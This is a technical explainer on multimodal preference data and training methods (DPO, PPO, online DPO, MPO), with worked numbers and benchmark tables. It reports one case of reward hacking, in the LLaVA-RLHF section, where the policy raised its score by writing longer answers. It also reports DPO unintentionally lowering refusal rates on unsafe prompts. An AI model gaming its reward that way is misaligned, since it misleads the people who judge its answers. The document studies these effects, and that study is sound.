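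The program can reject a correct answer because of its wording. If the known answer is "sofa", a simple comparison counts a final answer of "couch" as wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore left out general questions about photographs and documents, and used this method for mathematics, science, charts and reading text in images.

The opposite error is harder to remove, because the program checks only the final answer. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and when it is, the faulty reasoning before it becomes part of the chosen answer. The answer key may also be debatable. One question in MMPR is why someone might own a teddy bear, coloured pencils and a patterned blanket. According to the key, the bear was a gift and the owner likes art, so a good argument that the owner is a child would become a rejected answer.

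### Spoiling an answer on purpose

When no known answer exists, developers can use the model's ordinary answer as the chosen one and create a worse answer as the rejected one. SeVa, STIC and part of Zhou and colleagues' method, POVID, produce the rejected answer by corrupting the image, for example with noise, and having the model respond to the corrupted version.

Wang and colleagues used a different method for the 750,000 MMPR pairs without a known answer. They call it dropout next-token prediction, or DropoutNTP:

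1. The model answers the question with the image. This is the chosen answer.
2. A program deletes the second half of the answer.
3. The model completes the remaining half without the image. The result is the rejected answer.

On M3CoT, this cost 571.2 tokens per pair, or 57.5% of the cost of RLAIF-V's method.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods by training InternVL2-8B on the prompts and chosen answers from RLAIF-V's data, varying only the rejected answers. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent.

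| Source of the rejected answers | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, mentions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.4 | 8.7 | 40.6 |
| POVID | 10.5 | 5.5 | 38.5 |
| STIC | 9.4 | 5.3 | 37.5 |
| SeVa | 9.1 | 4.6 | 39.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3 | 3.9 | 32.3 |
| DropoutNTP | 7.6 | 4.1 | 31.3 |

DropoutNTP and RLAIF-V are effectively tied, differing by about one description in 300 on Object HalBench and one question in 96 on MMHal-Bench. However, every run used chosen answers that had passed RLAIF-V's checks, whereas the chosen answers in this part of MMPR are the model's unchecked outputs. The experiment shows that DropoutNTP produces good rejected answers, but not that the whole procedure can replace RLAIF-V's at 57.5% of the cost.

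Completions written without the image work better than answers to corrupted images. Wang and colleagues reviewed samples by hand and found the completions to be stronger negatives. They attribute this to how open models are trained, which is on clean images and on text alone, but rarely on corrupted images. Because corrupted images are unfamiliar input, the answers to them are much worse than anything the model writes in normal use, and training the model to avoid such mistakes improves it little.

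Text without an image is still a familiar input for the model, which continues it with whatever usually comes next. The rejected answer is therefore fluent and plausible, and it contains the kind of guess that training should discourage, because the model can also guess this way when it has the image. Mild noise in the image can produce such guesses too, as when "fork" became more probable than "plate" in Zhou and colleagues' example, but the developer has to find the right amount.

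The two answers also share their first half, so they differ only in the second. However, the shared half can contain enough information to answer the question. One example in MMPR asks where a woman in a picture is, and the shared half already places her in a public park and mentions grass, trees, benches and other people. The completion generated without the image also places her in a park, so the rejected answer is as correct as the chosen one, only vaguer.

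Length can also reveal which response was chosen. For MMPR questions without a known answer, chosen responses average 211 tokens and rejected ones 171. For questions with a known answer, chosen responses are shorter, averaging 300 tokens against 351 for rejected ones. Training on only one of these parts of MMPR could therefore teach the model to write longer or shorter responses regardless of quality.

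### Pairs that are too easy or too hard

A pair is easy if the rejected answer is obviously worse, and hard if the two are close. Suppose that training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by a, and that of the rejected answer by b, both measured from the reference model. The DPO loss for the pair is −ln σ(β(a − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant. The strength with which the pair pushes a and b apart is

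push = β · σ(−β(a − b))

Before training, a − b is zero for every pair, so easy and hard pairs push equally, by 0.1 when β is 0.2. The push drops to 0.02 when a − b reaches 11, which means the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's has grown about 60,000-fold. If a − b instead falls to −11, the push rises to 0.18.

The model quickly learns to separate easy pairs, because any crude difference between the two answers is enough. But the effect of these pairs on training fades slowly. If they make up most of the data, they keep moving the model away from the reference model long after it can tell the answers apart, which can damage its other abilities.

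In a hard pair, the two answers share much of their text, and the tokens before the first difference cancel out of a − b. The main danger is a wrong label. If the rejected answer is correct, what the model learns from other pairs works against the label. a − b then stays near or below zero, and the bad pair continues to influence training about as strongly as it did at the start, or more.

DA-DPO, the method of Qiu and colleagues, uses two existing models to estimate how easy each pair is, and raises β for easier pairs. CLIP measures how much better the chosen answer fits the image than the rejected one does, and LLaVA-1.5 measures how much more probable the chosen answer is. The method converts each gap to a number between 0 and 1, averages the two numbers with more weight on the model that more often scores the chosen answer higher, and adds 1. It then multiplies β by the result, so β ranges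 from 0.2 for the hardest pairs to 0.4 for the easiest.

The test used 180,000 pairs from BPO, a dataset whose rejected answers came from weakening the image or having a language model insert errors. The results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two columns give the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination, so lower is better. GQA and SeedBench test general understanding of images.

| Training | AMBER | Object HalBench | GQA | SeedBench | LLaVA-Bench |
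|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 66.1 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 35.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 57.8 | 70.5 |
| DA-DPO | 28.0 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 75.4 |

DA-DPO reduced hallucination more than DPO did and avoided most of the damage to general understanding. Removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs worked less well, with SeedBench scores of 50.3 to 52.2.

It is less clear that difficulty explains the gain. The multiplier averages about 1.5, so DA-DPO's β is typically 0.3, compared with 0.2 for ordinary DPO. A higher β keeps any model closer to its reference. The main comparisons don't include ordinary DPO with a β of 0.3, which would separate the two effects. The DPO scores in the table also come from a model that BPO's developers trained and released.

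Qiu and colleagues found more direct evidence by sorting the pairs by difficulty, dividing them into quarters and running ordinary DPO on each. When CLIP estimated difficulty, training on the hardest quarter lowered the Object HalBench rate from 54.7% to 41.3%, while training on the easiest lowered it only to 52.7%. When LLaVA estimated difficulty, there was no such trend. The second-hardest quarter did best, at 42.3%, while the hardest gave 46.7% and the easiest 46.3%. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the hardest quarter contains mislabelled pairs.

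Zhang and colleagues made almost the same change to DPO for the opposite reason. They too raise β when their reward model gives the two answers very different scores, but they do so to give these clear pairs more influence. Both accounts fit the formula for the push, because a higher β makes clear pairs count for more early in training and for less later on. Doubling β from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles a pair's push at the start, but the two pushes are equal when a − b reaches about 4.4, and at 11 the pair with the higher β has only a quarter of the push.

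In *S2H-DPO*, Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026) use "hard" to describe the task rather than how close the answers are. They built 20,000 pairs at each of three levels, and every question comes with several images. Questions at the first level name the image to look at, as in "What is the color of the car in Image 2?" At the second level, the model has to combine information from named images, for example by adding up the shapes in them. At the third, it has to find the right image itself, as in "Caption the image containing a peacock".

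The second level needs no judge, because labels or generated scenes give the correct answer. For the third level, a captioning model produces the chosen answer by describing the peacock image. It then produces the rejected answer by captioning the whole set of images without being told what to look for. Shukla and colleagues discard the quarter of these pairs whose answers are most similar, since the rejected answer may have described the right image by accident. DA-DPO keeps pairs with similar answers and gives them the lowest β.

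Training on a mix of all three levels raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average on three multi-image benchmarks from 43.7% to 49.0%. SFT on the chosen answers alone reached 46.9%, so the comparison with rejected answers accounts for about two of the five points gained. Training on the levels in order from simple to hard reached only 45.6%. Much of the benefit came from the second level, since training on it alone reached 48.1%. Training on single-image preference data can lower multi-image performance, and the average fell to 41.0% with LLaVA-RLHF and 26.4% with POVID.

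### Choosing a source

The right source depends on which errors the developer wants to remove and whether anything cheaper than a person can detect them.

| Source of pairs | Choose it when | Main cost | Check for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction (RLHF-V) | Long answers contain specific errors and the budget covers a few thousand answers | Rewriting each answer | Details the model can't see |
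| Human ranking (MM-RLHF) | The aim is broad, including helpfulness and safety | Over 8 minutes per long question | Little effect on any one fault |
| Ranking by a strong model (Silkie) | There are many open-ended prompts, and a sample shows that the judge agrees with people | Judge model's fees | Errors on short answers and unanswerable questions |
| Claim-by-claim checks (RLAIF-V) | Long descriptions need to be accurate and human labels cost too much | 992.7 tokens per pair on M3CoT | Shared blind spots, omissions |
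| Known answers (MMPR) | Questions have short answers that a program can check | Several solutions per question | Lucky guesses, correct answers in other words |
| Completion without the image (DropoutNTP) | There is no known answer and the model's own answers are mostly right | 571.2 tokens per pair on M3CoT | Rejected answers that are correct |
| Corrupted images (SeVa, STIC, POVID) | A quick baseline is enough | Extra answers from the model | Rejected answers that are too obviously wrong |
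| Existing labels and generated scenes (S2H-DPO) | The model must compare or search several images | Building the image sets | Narrow question templates |

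## Training on preferences: reward models, PPO and DPO

The two main ways to train a model on preference pairs are DPO and RLHF, which usually uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Both optimise the same objective under the same assumption about how people choose, so the DPO loss follows from the RLHF objective in a few lines of algebra.

### Turning comparisons into scores

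The shared assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer y to an input x a hidden score r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the accurate description of the boat scores 2 and the one that mentions fishing poles scores 1, people should prefer the accurate one 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Comparisons therefore show how far apart two answers are, but not how good either one is.

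A reward model is a network that estimates r. Its loss for one pair is

L = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

With scores of 2 for the accurate description and 1 for the other, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the accurate one and 1.31 if not. When annotators disagree, the gap between the scores that gives the lowest average loss depends on how they split. If 73 out of 100 choose the accurate description, that gap is about 1.

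### What PPO does with the scores

The reinforcement learning step trains the policy π to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy is from the reference model π_ref. It is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the policy generates. The constant β sets the strength of this penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

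The reward arrives only after the software has picked a whole sequence of tokens, and there is no way to differentiate through those picks. PPO instead learns by trial:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the software subtracts the penalty for drifting.
3. A fourth network, the value model, predicts from the prompt and the answer so far what the result will be. The actual result minus this prediction is called the advantage.
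4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy: once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, in the intended direction, that token stops contributing.

Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and has become about 400 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 400 is about 6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.6 and the reward after the penalty is 1.4. If the value model predicted 1.0, the advantage is 0.4, so training makes the answer more probable still.

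### Deriving DPO from the same objective

DPO removes the reward model and the sampling. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts by asking which policy would maximise the objective if nothing limited the choice. The solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy, π*, multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. It is optimal because the objective equals β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*.

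Suppose an input has two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 under the reference model and rewards of 0 and 0.1. With β at 0.1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.6 and 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09, so the optimal policy picks the better answer 64% of the time. With β at 1, it does so only 42% of the time, barely more than the reference model's 40%.

For a real model, nobody can compute Z(x), because the number of possible answers is astronomical. But the formula also works in reverse, giving the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

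r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Replace π* with the policy in training, and the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer becomes σ(β(a − b)), where a and b are again the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers since the reference model. The negative logarithm of this is the DPO loss:

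L = −ln σ(β(a − b))

This loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with β·a and β·b as the two scores, so the policy serves as its own reward model.

The equivalence holds for an ideal policy and preference data that covers every possible answer, but real preference pairs cover very few. DPO trains only on these pairs, so it gets little information about how probable other answers should be, whereas PPO receives a score for whatever the policy generates. The two methods can therefore produce quite different models from the same pairs.

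### One DPO update in numbers

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has just begun, so the policy and the reference model are identical. An answer's log-probability is large in magnitude because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −40 | −38 | a = 2 |
| Rejected answer | −50 | −52 | b = −2 |
| β(a − b) | 0 | 0.4 | |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.513 | |

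The loss starts at ln 2, or 0.693, even though the chosen answer is already 22,000 times as probable as the rejected one, because DPO measures only the change since the reference model. After the update, a − b is 4, so the ratio between the two probabilities has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The implied probability that a person prefers the chosen answer rises from 50% to 60%, and the push on the pair falls from 0.050 to 0.040. A real update would usually change these numbers less.

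The loss would also be 0.513 if the two log-probabilities had fallen to −42 and −56. A fall in the chosen answer's log-probability is known as likelihood displacement.

The shrinking push matters because without it, training can keep lowering the rejected answer's probability indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler loss without this weighting, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

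### LLaVA-RLHF as a complete example

LLaVA-RLHF (2023) applied the whole RLHF procedure to a multimodal model. Sun and colleagues first improved the demonstrations. They kept 98,000 of LLaVA's machine-written conversations, held back another 60,000 for the later stages, and added 83,000 yes/no questions, 16,000 multiple-choice questions and 23,000 captions from human-annotated datasets.

For the preference data, they took 10,000 of the conversations they had held back and sampled new final answers from the SFT model at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to the model's unadjusted probabilities. Annotators then compared the answers, prioritising honesty over helpfulness.

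The labels are probably noisy. One worked example in the annotators' instructions, as printed in the paper, marks the first of two answers about a sleeping cat as having fewer hallucinations, but then explains that the first contains an error and the second is accurate.

The reward model started from the 13-billion-parameter SFT model and scored answers from policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters. PPO training used 72,000 prompts, of which 50,000 came from the held-back conversations and 22,000 were multiple-choice and yes/no questions. A reward model can score answers to prompts that no annotator has labelled, so 10,000 comparisons were enough for this much larger set. PPO uses a lot of memory because it needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model at once. Sun and colleagues trained with LoRA to fit all four on one GPU.

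The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter policy. MMHal-Bench scores run from 0 to 6, and higher is better in every column.

| Training | Demonstrations | Reward model | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Original | – | 38.7 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| SFT | Improved | – | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | Original | 7 billion | 40.0 | 78.2 | 85.4 | 1.4 |
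| Plain RLHF | Improved | 7 billion | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | Improved | 13 billion | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with added facts | Improved | 13 billion | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Better demonstrations account for the entire gain on MMBench, from 38.7 to 52.1, and on POPE. Preference training slightly lowered the MMBench score at this size but raised the 13-billion-parameter policy's score from 57.5 to 60.1. It helped most clearly on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates open-ended answers.

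On MMHal-Bench, plain RLHF scored 1.8, no better than SFT on the same demonstrations, while the version with added facts reached 2.1. However, the share of answers containing a hallucination did not fall. It went from 67% after SFT to 68% after the full procedure, and from 55% to 57% for the larger policy. The score can still rise because GPT-4 also grades answers on how informative they are. Among answers with a hallucination, an informative one gets 2 and an uninformative one gets 0. LLaVA-RLHF's higher score therefore came from more informative answers.

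The model did become more cautious in one respect. On POPE, where "yes" is correct half the time, the smaller policy's share of "yes" answers fell from 47.1% to 41.8%, but its overall accuracy didn't improve. In one example from the paper where caution helped, the models were asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the photograph showed only a parked motorcycle. The SFT model answered that it was a man, while LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image didn't contain enough information.

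### Longer answers as reward hacking

Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of plain RLHF on MMHal-Bench to reward hacking. During PPO, the policy raised its score by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

The reward model starts from the SFT model and inherits its weak visual recognition. If the SFT model can't identify a blurred shape as a fishing pole, the reward model probably can't either. Length and detail are much easier to detect. If longer answers tend to win in the preference data, the reward model can learn to reward length, and PPO will then reinforce longer answers through trial and error. Each additional sentence is also another chance to hallucinate. Some of the gain on LLaVA-Bench could also come from length, since, as Sun and colleagues note, automated judges may favour long answers too.

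They made several changes to the reward:

- **Captions.** For general questions, the reward model also receives five human-written captions of the image, both when it learns from the comparisons and when it scores the policy. For some multiple-choice questions, it receives written explanations of the answer instead. It can then notice that no caption mentions fishing poles without having to find them in the picture.
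- **Length.** The software adjusts the reward in proportion to the number of tokens. An answer of 448 tokens, half the maximum, loses 5 points on a general question and 20 on a request for a detailed description. On questions that call for complex reasoning, it gains 1.25, because there a longer answer can be useful.
- **Correctness.** A correct answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question earns 2 points.
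- **Completeness.** An unfinished answer loses 8 points.

The run that scored 2.1 combined these changes, so the rise from 1.8 doesn't show how much the captions contributed. Captions also mention only what their writers thought worth describing, so a reward model that relies on them may penalise a true detail that the captions omit. PPO can use this method only on images that already have captions.

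### Filtering the demonstrations instead

A developer can also use a reward model to score the existing demonstrations, discard the worst and run ordinary SFT on the rest, which takes less compute than PPO. Sun and colleagues used their caption-assisted reward model to remove 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's data. The LLaVA-Bench scores were 81.8, 81.5 and 81.2 respectively, compared with 81.0 for the unfiltered data, and scores on the other three benchmarks hardly changed.

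They offer two explanations. The reward model may not have been good enough. Filtered SFT also gives no negative feedback, so the model never learns that one of its own answers was wrong. Removing a demonstration that mentions imaginary fishing poles does not make the model less likely to mention them, whereas PPO makes such mentions less likely as soon as the model produces one and gets a low score.

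A third reason is probably that a reward model that checks answers against captions will find few contradictions in LLaVA's demonstrations, because GPT-4 wrote them from captions too. The experiment still suggests that much of the data was redundant, since removing 70% of it did no measurable harm.

### Online DPO

Ordinary, or offline, DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. If the policy learns from the boat pair to stop inventing fishing poles, later passes over that pair will change it little, and the data won't cover any new error it has picked up. In online DPO, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, a second model labels the better one, and the policy trains on that pair before writing the next. A model does the labelling because paying people to do it throughout training would cost too much. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey,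 gives the online version the same loss as offline DPO, so the two differ only in where the pairs come from.

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo et al. (2024) used a language model as the annotator. In their human evaluations on text tasks, the online version beat offline methods and RLHF.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of Mistral AI models that accept images and have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT, the developers sampled two answers to each prompt from the current policy at a temperature of 0.7. They then ranked the answers with a pairwise reward model, which reads the conversation and both answers together and predicts which one a person would prefer, without scoring either one separately.

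The predictions are probabilities, and the developers used them in the loss instead of a simple choice of winner. If the reward model gives the first answer a probability q of being better, the loss amounts to

L = −q · ln σ(β(a − b)) − (1 − q) · ln σ(−β(a − b))

where a and b now belong to the first and second answers. When q is 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss, which keeps falling however far apart the answers move. When q is 0.8, the loss is lowest where β(a − b) is 1.39, and beyond that point the push reverses. When q is 0.5, the pair pushes the policy back towards the reference model's view of the two answers. A doubtful comparison therefore does much less damage than it would with a hard label.

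This only works if the probabilities are accurate. A reward model might output 95% on pairs that it ranks correctly 80% of the time. The developers corrected for such errors by dividing the reward model's raw scores by a constant, called the temperature. A temperature of about 2.1 would turn 95% into 80%. They also rescaled the DPO loss to make it less sensitive to the choice of β.

Sampling from the current policy exposes faults specific to it. Small models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, and a dataset of other models' answers would contain few examples of this. In Ministral 3's training, any answer that fell into an infinite loop automatically lost the preference comparison. The policy could also run tools while writing its answers, which improved its tool use.

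The reward model takes only text as input. It can penalise a rambling answer or an ignored instruction, but when two answers disagree about what is in the boat, it cannot check them against the image and can only score them on plausibility.

*Ministral 3* reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO, but gives no figures for this comparison. The versions trained to reason step by step received online DPO after GRPO, and the two larger models then scored substantially higher on chat benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations, so the company released it.

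### PPO, offline DPO or online DPO?

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, compared it with PPO on text. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries in about 61% of cases and PPO's in 57%. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, those figures fell to 36% and 26%. When human judges compared the two methods' summaries of Reddit posts directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. But the researchers tested models of at most 6 billion parameters, and their PPO baselines were not always strong. On dialogue, they couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, a language model without any fine-tuning. The results show that DPO can compete with PPO, but they don't establish that it is generally better.

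Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training more carefully in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using the same loss and the same preference labels for both. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that moves a − b towards a fixed target. A model with 11 billion parameters labelled all the pairs in place of human judges. The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, the team fitted a preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's own answers. The online policy therefore had no additional information about what the judge preferred.

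Even so, online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best result was higher on all four text datasets. The advantage was large for summarising and helpfulness, and smaller for chat and harmlessness. Both policies eventually got worse as they drifted further from the SFT model, so offline DPO can over-optimise even though it has no reward model to exploit.

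Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. This helped little on three of the four datasets, so the variety of the answers can't be the main reason. Answers from a fully trained online policy didn't help much either, despite their high quality. Using answers close to those of the SFT model from which training started did help. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that slightly outdated answers are acceptable.

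This supports a compromise in which the developer samples a large set of answers, labels them, runs DPO and repeats. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the win rate over the reference model on a safety dataset rose from 71.0% after the second round to 78.3% after the third. But the reward model that supplied the preferences was also used to score the wins, so these figures would not reveal reward hacking. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which samples 16 answers per prompt in each round, also uses standard benchmarks to check for reward hacking.

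Tang and colleagues found that offline policies learned to tell the preferred answer from the other in 60% to 70% of the training pairs, while online policies stayed near 50% yet wrote better answers. The accuracy on preference pairs that training software commonly displays during a DPO run is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the output.

All this evidence comes from text, and it conflicts with the on-policy result from MM-RLHF, where all eight samples were sometimes wrong. Online training can only choose among answers the policy produces. If the model can't read a street sign, it is unlikely to give the right name in a second sample, though it may admit that the sign is illegible.

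Offline DPO is a sensible first choice for a developer who has a fixed set of human comparisons and limited computing power. It needs no sampling during training, and the developer can inspect every pair in advance. Sampling the answers from the SFT model beforehand gives some of the benefit of online training. Online DPO is worth the extra sampling and labelling when a reliable model is available to label new answers, or when the policy has faults that show up only in its own output. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), which proposes a rival method that uses scores, argues that online DPO's binary labels hold back the use of language models as annotators. PPO suits tasks where the reward is a sum of several terms, as in LLaVA-RLHF, because it can use any number as a reward and needs no pairs once the reward model exists.

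The table gives settings from published runs.

| Method | Models needed during training | Example | Learning rate | β | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward, value | Sun and colleagues, with LoRA | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 512 |
| Offline DPO | Policy, reference | Rafailov and colleagues | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries | 64 |
| Online training with IPO | Policy, reference, preference model | Tang and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 32 |

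The PPO run took about 500 steps and the IPO run 4,000. β works slightly differently in IPO than in DPO, so the IPO value doesn't carry over to DPO.

The learning rate is the easiest of these to get wrong. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO became popular only after people had worked out the right data and settings, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates". Rafailov and colleagues' default is 1 × 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the peak rate in the Youtu-VL recipe for SFT (2 × 10⁻⁵), so keeping the SFT rate for the preference stage may damage the model within a few hundred steps. LoRA runs can generally use higher rates.

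## Keeping a demonstration loss inside the preference stage

Many recipes keep an SFT loss during the preference stage, usually on the chosen answers, because the DPO loss can keep falling while the chosen answer becomes less probable. This effect, called likelihood displacement, is possible because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

### How the loss can fall along with the chosen answer

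The table compares the DPO update from the earlier example with one that lowers the log-probabilities of both answers. Both updates use β = 0.1 and a chosen answer of 20 tokens.

| | Chosen answer rises | Chosen answer falls |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer's log-probability | −40 to −38 | −40 to −42 |
| Rejected answer's log-probability | −50 to −52 | −50 to −60 |
| β(a − b) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| DPO loss | 0.513 | 0.371 |
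| SFT loss per token | 1.900 | 2.100 |
| Sum of the two losses | 2.413 | 2.471 |

The DPO loss is lower for the second update, even though the chosen answer loses 86% of its probability, because the rejected answer loses a larger share. The probability they lose goes to answers outside the pair. Adding the SFT loss makes the combined loss lower for the first update, because the SFT loss depends on the probability of the chosen answer and not on the gap between the two answers.

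In this example, the reversal happens at any SFT weight above 0.71. If the answer had 200 tokens and the same total log-probabilities, the weight would have to exceed 7, because averaging over the tokens shrinks the difference to 0.02. Some recipes sum the token losses instead, which makes the difference 4 at any length, so a weight of 0.04 is enough. A weight copied from another recipe may therefore have almost no effect or overwhelm the preferences.

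The SFT term's upward push on the chosen answer's log-probability also stays constant at 1/20, or 0.05. DPO's push starts at the same strength but drops to 0.018 by the time a − b reaches 15.

### Where the lost probability goes

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer, even though every update pushes that probability up and the rejected answer's down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* and traced it to the similarity between the two answers.

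A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its internal state with that token's vector. Suppose these vectors had only two numbers, one for how negative a word is and one for how mild: (2, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its state along the difference between their vectors, (−1, 2), towards less negative and milder words. For each unit of movement, the score of "Never" falls by 5, the score of "No" stays the same, since 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, and the score of "Yes" rises by 4. "Yes" therefore ends up taking probability from "No", even though "Yes" was not in the training pair.

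Razin and colleagues proved a general version for single-token answers. The chosen token's log-probability falls faster the more its vector resembles the rejected token's, and the more the vectors of other probable tokens point along the difference between those two vectors.

They then tested three text models on prompts containing a statement and a question about whether the model agrees with it. They ran a short round of SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

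| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" in other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

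In the first row, the probability moved to other ways of writing the same answer, which is harmless. In the other rows, some of the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning. IPO gave similar results, and so did models that had skipped the SFT round.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

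H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each internal vector freely, but the score worked well in practice. The researchers ranked the pairs in two text datasets by score, took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking and trained on each group separately. On one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the chosen answers' log-probability always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

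In pairs with high scores, the rejected answer is often longer than the chosen one. MMPR's pairs with known answers also have longer rejected answers, so they may be more prone to displacement than the rest of that dataset.

The most worrying result is that DPO can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often, even when refusal is the only goal of the training. For each unsafe prompt, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from the model they were about to train, and a judge model marked refusals as better. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

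Adding an SFT term prevented the fall. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate further. This complicates the case for on-policy data, since two samples from the same model are often near-duplicates. A developer who samples pairs from the SFT model should discard those in which both answers do the same thing.

Displacement isn't always harmful, though. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that the lost probability usually goes to answers that are just as good. They tested only text models, so evidence on images has to come from other studies.

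### The three terms of MPO

Wang and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained InternVL2 models on MMPR with DPO alone. The models sometimes repeated themselves or gave poor explanations. Their remedy, mixed preference optimisation (MPO), adds three losses:

L = 0.8 · L_preference + 0.2 · L_quality + 1 · L_generation

The preference loss is the ordinary DPO loss. The generation loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens. The quality loss comes from a method called BCO, which trains the model as a classifier that should accept the chosen answer and refuse the rejected one:

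L_quality = −ln σ(βa − δ) − ln σ(δ − βb)

As before, a and b are the changes in log-probability relative to the reference model, and δ is a moving average of recent values of βa and βb. Each answer now has its own term, which Wang and colleagues intend as a measure of its absolute quality.

This loss doesn't prevent displacement by itself. With δ at 0, it is 1.196 for the update that raises the chosen answer's probability in the worked example and 1.111 for the update that lowers it, so, like DPO, it favours the second. If both answers lose probability slowly, δ falls too and the loss hardly changes. The full MPO loss favours the first update, at 2.550 against 2.619, only because it includes the generation loss.

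### What MPO added to SFT

Like most open models of its time, InternVL2-8B did worse when it reasoned step by step, scoring 56.8% on MathVista compared with 58.3% when it answered directly. To test whether preferences were needed to fix this, Wang and colleagues trained one copy with MPO and another with SFT on the same chosen answers.

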